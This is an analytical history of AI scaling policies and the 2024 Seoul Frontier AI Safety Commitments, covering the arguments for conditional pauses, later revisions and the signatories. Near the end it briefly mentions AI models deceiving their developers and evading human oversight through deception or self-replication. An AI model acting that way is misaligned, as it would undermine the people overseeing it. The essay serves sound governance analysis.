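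In a post on a later rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) took some credit for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, writing that its policy had encouraged other companies and that these two followed "within a few months". That timing is plausible for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Both companies had also told the UK government in October 2023 that they were working on such policies, so Anthropic's example and the UK's request could each have encouraged them.

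### The case for conditional commitments

The fullest early argument for these promises is on ARC Evals' page. ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of its intellectual content, and thanked Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, for help with framing and language. The argument has five premises:

1. People disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, but they can agree on a rule that stops development only if tests reveal a danger.
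2. Tests can give warning before a model becomes too dangerous to handle.
3. A company can work out in advance which safeguards each dangerous ability calls for.
4. A company that wants to keep training will build those safeguards sooner, and will stop if it fails to.
5. Rules that companies try out voluntarily will make good regulation easier to write.

ARC Evals concluded that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe compared with business as usual. It admitted that the science of testing was very new and that tests might miss real dangers or repeatedly raise false alarms.

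Anthropic's later experience confirms that this was a serious weakness. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

### Objections and replies

Nate Soares, who had criticised the UK's request, thought it good that companies were starting to name conditions for a pause, but complained that even the most conscientious developers gave only "vague conditions". In the comments on his post, one reader quoted a sharper criticism from another forum user, Habryka, who argued that Anthropic's promise to take certain security measures before continuing might never cause a pause, because the company was confident it could take them. A defender replied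 that this was the purpose of a conditional pause, since a company can avoid stopping by preparing early enough and so has a reason to prepare. A prediction market at the time gave a 35 percent chance that Anthropic's security promises would cause a pause of at least a month.

Anthropic's own account partly supports both sides. The company introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and wrote in 2026 that the policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. It also said it had been able to do this alone and at reasonable cost, which fits the critics' view that the early requirements could be met without a drastic halt.

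Critics also objected that Anthropic had left ASL-4 undefined. One commenter pointed out that the company could publish a short definition, promise slightly better security and continue training. A defender conceded that this part of the policy was an "IOU", but argued that nobody could yet write sensible rules for models that did not exist. The critics' worry proved justified. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. The same revision added some higher capability thresholds, but in 2026 Anthropic described its higher safety levels as still largely undefined.

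A more basic objection was that these policies let a company keep scaling until a test indicates danger, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must first show that their activity is safe. One critic feared that governments would copy the weaker rule into law. A defender of the policies agreed that the burden of proof should probably fall on those who want to scale, but worried that gathering evidence of safety might require building larger models.

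The objection applies mainly to models below the thresholds. Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model only after a clean result from expert red-teamers, and OpenAI required "dependable evidence" that a model with critical abilities was aligned. But these stricter rules apply only if a company's tests detect that its model has become dangerous, so poor tests would leave the burden with the critics.

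In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) against people who wanted an immediate pause. He argued that pause campaigners lacked a coherent policy, while good RSPs were a concrete and necessary first step. He called the idea "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that a company may build larger models only if its test results allow it. His argument is a good reason to prefer a specific rule to a vague demand, but it does not show that Anthropic's rule was strict enough.

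Other readers feared that voluntary policies would replace regulation. ARC Evals edited its page in October 2023 to clarify that it did not intend this and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice, have since required developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which supports the hope that voluntary practice would inform regulation. But Anthropic found that government action had been slow and that safety had gained little traction at the US federal level.

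Another danger was that careful companies would stop while reckless ones continued. ARC Evals suggested an exception that would let a company keep scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies, including pressing for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, board and government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2023 exception was narrower, covering only an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

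### The promise to pause in 2026

Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying work on highly capable models if it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong case for safety, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It may still pause voluntarily. In November it postponed training its next flagship model until January, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, kept conditional limits. OpenAI will not deploy a model with high capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it requires safeguards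 during development if a model reaches the critical level.

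## How the UK and South Korea prepared the Seoul text

By May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each set out their own conditions for holding back a dangerous model. In Seoul, 16 companies made such a promise in a common text. The UK and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, had about six months to arrange this, building on the outcomes of the Bletchley Park summit of 1 and 2 November 2023.

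### What Bletchley left in place

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

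On the second day a smaller group, without China, discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including Mistral AI and xAI, neither of which had made the White House pledges. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. The companies promised only to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They set no date, did not define testers' access, and did not agree on what would follow a bad result.

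The UK's new AI Safety Institute would do the British share of the testing, and its first task was to get its methods ready for the models due in 2024. But the UK government wrote in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, that the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe. If the institute found a dangerous capability, it would raise it with the developer, who would still decide whether to release the model. It therefore mattered what each company had promised to do about bad test results.

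Donelan had chaired a roundtable on this subject at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists the roundtable's topics as risk thresholds, risk assessment, advance commitments to specific safeguards, governance, and choices in model development. Most of the Seoul text falls under these headings. Participants concluded that company policies had to develop further in a matter of "months, not years". They also saw the policies as a baseline that could not replace government standards and regulation.

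Participants left several bolder ideas for the later summits in Korea and France. One was that governments might require proof of safety once a model reached certain capabilities, creating "gates" it had to pass before release. Several participants also expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The Seoul text includes a weaker version of the gates, which companies design and operate themselves, and does not address the need for a legal basis.

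### From November to May

In December Donelan told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she had called on the leading companies to adopt responsible capability scaling "as a minimum" (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Less than seven weeks earlier, DSIT had presented the same practice as one of several options. Donelan also gave a practical reason for working through companies. A law takes about a year to pass in Britain, and she expected the next models within six months.

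In its February response, the UK government turned this into a plan for 2024 to update its own guidance and encourage companies to develop their scaling policies. The government also confirmed that Donelan's 2023 request had built on the White House commitments. It said she had written to seven companies, which supports the view that Inflection received the same request as the others and replied late.

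The government had not decided at what stage a pause might be necessary, and listed this among its open questions for future regulation. Three months later, 16 companies promised to stop under certain conditions, although no government had yet settled what those conditions should be. The government had also warned that voluntary measures would become much harder to govern if more firms built highly capable systems. The Seoul text increased the number of companies involved from seven to 16.

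Within a week of Bletchley, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT described the next meeting as a "mini virtual summit" to review progress and prepare for a second full one (*MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance*, 2023). The ministry planned to consider a testing framework and safety institutes, and to consult the private sector, but did not mention new promises by companies. Its delegates had told other countries at Bletchley that Korea favoured minimal regulation, and a voluntary text would suit that position.

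By April 2024 the hosts had larger plans, and the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) lists "further commitments from developers" on the agenda. It also names Imran Shafi, DSIT's director of AI policy, and Henry de Zoete, the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, as the two people leading the British preparations. It does not name any Korean counterparts or describe the commitments.

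Neither government appears to have published an account of the negotiation, so it is unknown who wrote the first draft, which companies asked for changes, what the Korean science ministry contributed, and who approached Naver and Samsung. Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, came closest to describing the process when he welcomed commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with the governments" of the two countries, but the UK government announced that the two governments had "secured" the commitments from the companies. Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that the heads of Samsung and Naver pledged during the summit to make AI safer, but this does not show how their companies came to sign.

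### The eight paragraphs

The text has three intended outcomes. Companies should manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, be accountable for doing so, and let outsiders see how they do it. Eight numbered paragraphs give the details. The table, based on AGORA's copy of the text, matches each paragraph with the closest of DSIT's seven scaling practices.

| Paragraph | What the companies promised | Closest UK practice | Main change |
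|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | 1 | Companies should consider tests by home governments |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model is to them | 2 | Companies should explain their thresholds, give examples and take outside advice |
| III | Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards | 3 and 4 | No specific safeguards for each threshold |
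| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold | 5 | A promise not to proceed replaces readiness to pause |
| V | Keep improving their assessments, thresholds and safeguards | None | New |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | 7 | No outside verification |
| VII | Publish how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, except where this would add risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | 6 | The public gets information too |
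| VIII | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | 7 | A company may answer that they are not |

DSIT had described what companies could do, while the Seoul paragraphs set out what they "will" do. The paragraphs commit companies much more firmly to having a framework than to letting anyone else judge it. For example, a company will set thresholds but only "should" take advice on them, including from its home government "as appropriate".

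Paragraph III is also weaker than DSIT's practice 3, because it only requires a company to explain how it will identify its safeguards, not to name them in advance.

### What happened to the White House list

In the preamble the companies also commit to "current best practices", which are the eight White House commitments from 2023 in shortened form. The item on societal risks no longer mentions bias, discrimination, privacy or the protection of children. The red-teaming item covers "severe and novel threats" but drops the 2023 promise to test for societal risks such as bias. The companies still promise to work toward sharing information, but no longer say with whom. The item on marking AI-generated content still doesn't cover text.

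The Seoul text improved on the scope of the July 2023 pledges in one respect. It uses the UK's definition of frontier AI, so it covers models that equal the best on the market, which the pledges had exempted. But it does not cover weaker models, so a signatory well behind the leaders could argue that it had no frontier model and therefore did not have to produce a framework.

### The deadline and the home governments

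The White House pledges had no deadlines, and DSIT's guidance was optional. The 16 Seoul companies promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025, though 13 of them still had to write one.

The text was also the first of its kind to give a role to home governments, meaning the governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. The idea resembles the Bletchley agreement on testing, in which governments took responsibility for models developed in their own countries, but no document shows that the drafters borrowed it from that agreement.

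This rule left the UK in an odd position, because it had written the scaling guidance and set up the first AI safety institute but was home government to almost none of the signatories. Nine were American and none was British, unless Google DeepMind is counted separately from its owner. Under Paragraph I, however, companies should also consider tests by other bodies that their home governments think appropriate, so the US government could, for example, name the British institute.

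### The promise to stop

At the end of paragraph IV, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The White House had obtained no such promise, and DSIT had only suggested that companies be ready to pause.

The text uses "threshold" in two senses, and how much the promise requires depends on which one applies. In paragraph II, a threshold is the point at which a risk becomes intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". This works like a capability threshold, because a model may pass it if its safeguards are good enough. In paragraph IV, the threshold is a limit on the risk that remains after mitigation.

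If a company defined its threshold as the ability to guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon, teaching a model with that ability to refuse would not bring it back below the threshold, because it would still have the ability. Read literally, paragraph IV would then forbid the model altogether, which is stricter than Anthropic's policy at the time. If the company instead defined its threshold as a certain chance of mass deaths, it could release the model once it judged that safeguards had made the chance small enough.

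The drafters probably intended the more permissive reading, since Anthropic would otherwise have signed a promise that conflicted with its own policy. A closing note allows companies to define thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. This flexibility let companies with quite different frameworks agree to the same wording, but it also makes their promises hard to compare.

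On either reading, the company chooses the threshold and judges whether its model is below it. The only general limit is that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. A company that set its thresholds very high could keep the promise without ever having to stop.

The companies may also change their approaches if they publish their reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic explained why it dropped its unilateral promise to pause. But the clause covers changes in how a company meets the commitments, and it is doubtful that it releases a company from the last sentence of paragraph IV.

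The text also does not define deployment, so it is unclear whether the promise covers a company's internal use of a model, for example to speed up AI research. It does not mention models that deceive their developers, or how to keep such models under control. These omissions matter because a company could face a severe risk before releasing anything to the public.

### Who signed

The 16 signatories included all seven companies that had made the White House pledges in July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM from the September group. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, xAI from the US, and Zhipu.ai from China. These seven were committing to those pledges for the first time, in the shorter form given in the preamble. Six companies from the September group, including Nvidia and Stability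 AI, were not among the 16.

Zhipu.ai's signature extended the commitments to a company in China, which was not part of the governments' testing agreement at Bletchley. China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul and joined the discussion on safety, but did not sign the resulting statement, which covered thresholds.

Zhipu.ai would take advice on its thresholds from its home government, China's, while OpenAI took advice from the US government, and the text has no procedure for comparing the results. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, seems to have had this kind of problem in mind when he wrote in his comment on the announcement that thresholds "need to be interoperable".

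### The Business Pledge and the ministers' statement

On 22 May, 14 companies joined a separate and much less demanding agreement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). They promised safety research, work on watermarking, cooperation with start-ups, training, and AI services for vulnerable groups. They also promised internal policies for managing risk, but did not have to set thresholds, publish a framework or say when they would stop developing or deploying a model.

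Eight companies joined both the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the Business Pledge. The other six in the Business Pledge were Adobe, Salesforce and the Korean firms Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. Cisco followed in August. Amazon, Meta and Zhipu.ai were among those that joined only the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The Korean science ministry's role is easier to see in the Business Pledge. Lee announced the pledge himself at the AI Global Forum, a Korean event held alongside the summit, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development"*. Its emphasis on innovation and inclusivity also matches the themes President Yoon Suk Yeol said the Seoul summit would add to the discussion of safety.

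The same day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in which governments planned to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples of dangerous abilities from the statement: meaningfully helping non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or self-replication. The companies' text does not mention evading oversight.

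Donelan said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would set thresholds for when risks become severe. But the governments only aimed to have proposals ready for discussion in France, where the companies' finished frameworks were due. The companies therefore had to set their thresholds before governments had agreed on when risks become severe.

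### First reactions

The UK government published more than 20 comments with its announcement, all favourable, but several supporters treated the commitments as a step toward law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, hoped the text would lay a foundation for domestic regulation.

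Beth Barnes of METR was pleased that so many parties had agreed to set out "red lines". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether a company was doing enough. Whether they do depends on how specific the published frameworks are, and the text leaves that largely to the companies.

The companies emphasised different things. OpenAI's Anna Makanju presented the company's Preparedness Framework as an example of the practice the text would spread. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named bias as one of the most pressing concerns, although the word had just been dropped from the White House list. Meta's Nick Clegg wrote about the open release of Llama 3 and did not mention thresholds.

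Open release makes the promise to stop harder to keep. Meta cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded the weights, so it has to make the right decision before release. The same applies to the Technology Innovation Institute, which used its comment to repeat its commitment to open-source models.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, gave a more mixed assessment in *The AI Seoul Summit*. In late April, it recalls, sceptics had expected a diminished successor to Bletchley. CSIS saw some merit in their complaint that the wider agenda had diluted the focus on safety. It still judged the summit important, mainly because more countries were setting up AI safety institutes and had agreed to link them in a network. The assessment does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

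More organisations later joined the original 16, and the UK government had added them to its list of signatories by 7 February 2025, days before the French summit. But at least four of the original signatories were missing from METR's 2025 list of twelve developers with published safety policies. Laws such as California's have since made publication compulsory for large developers, whether or not they signed in Seoul.
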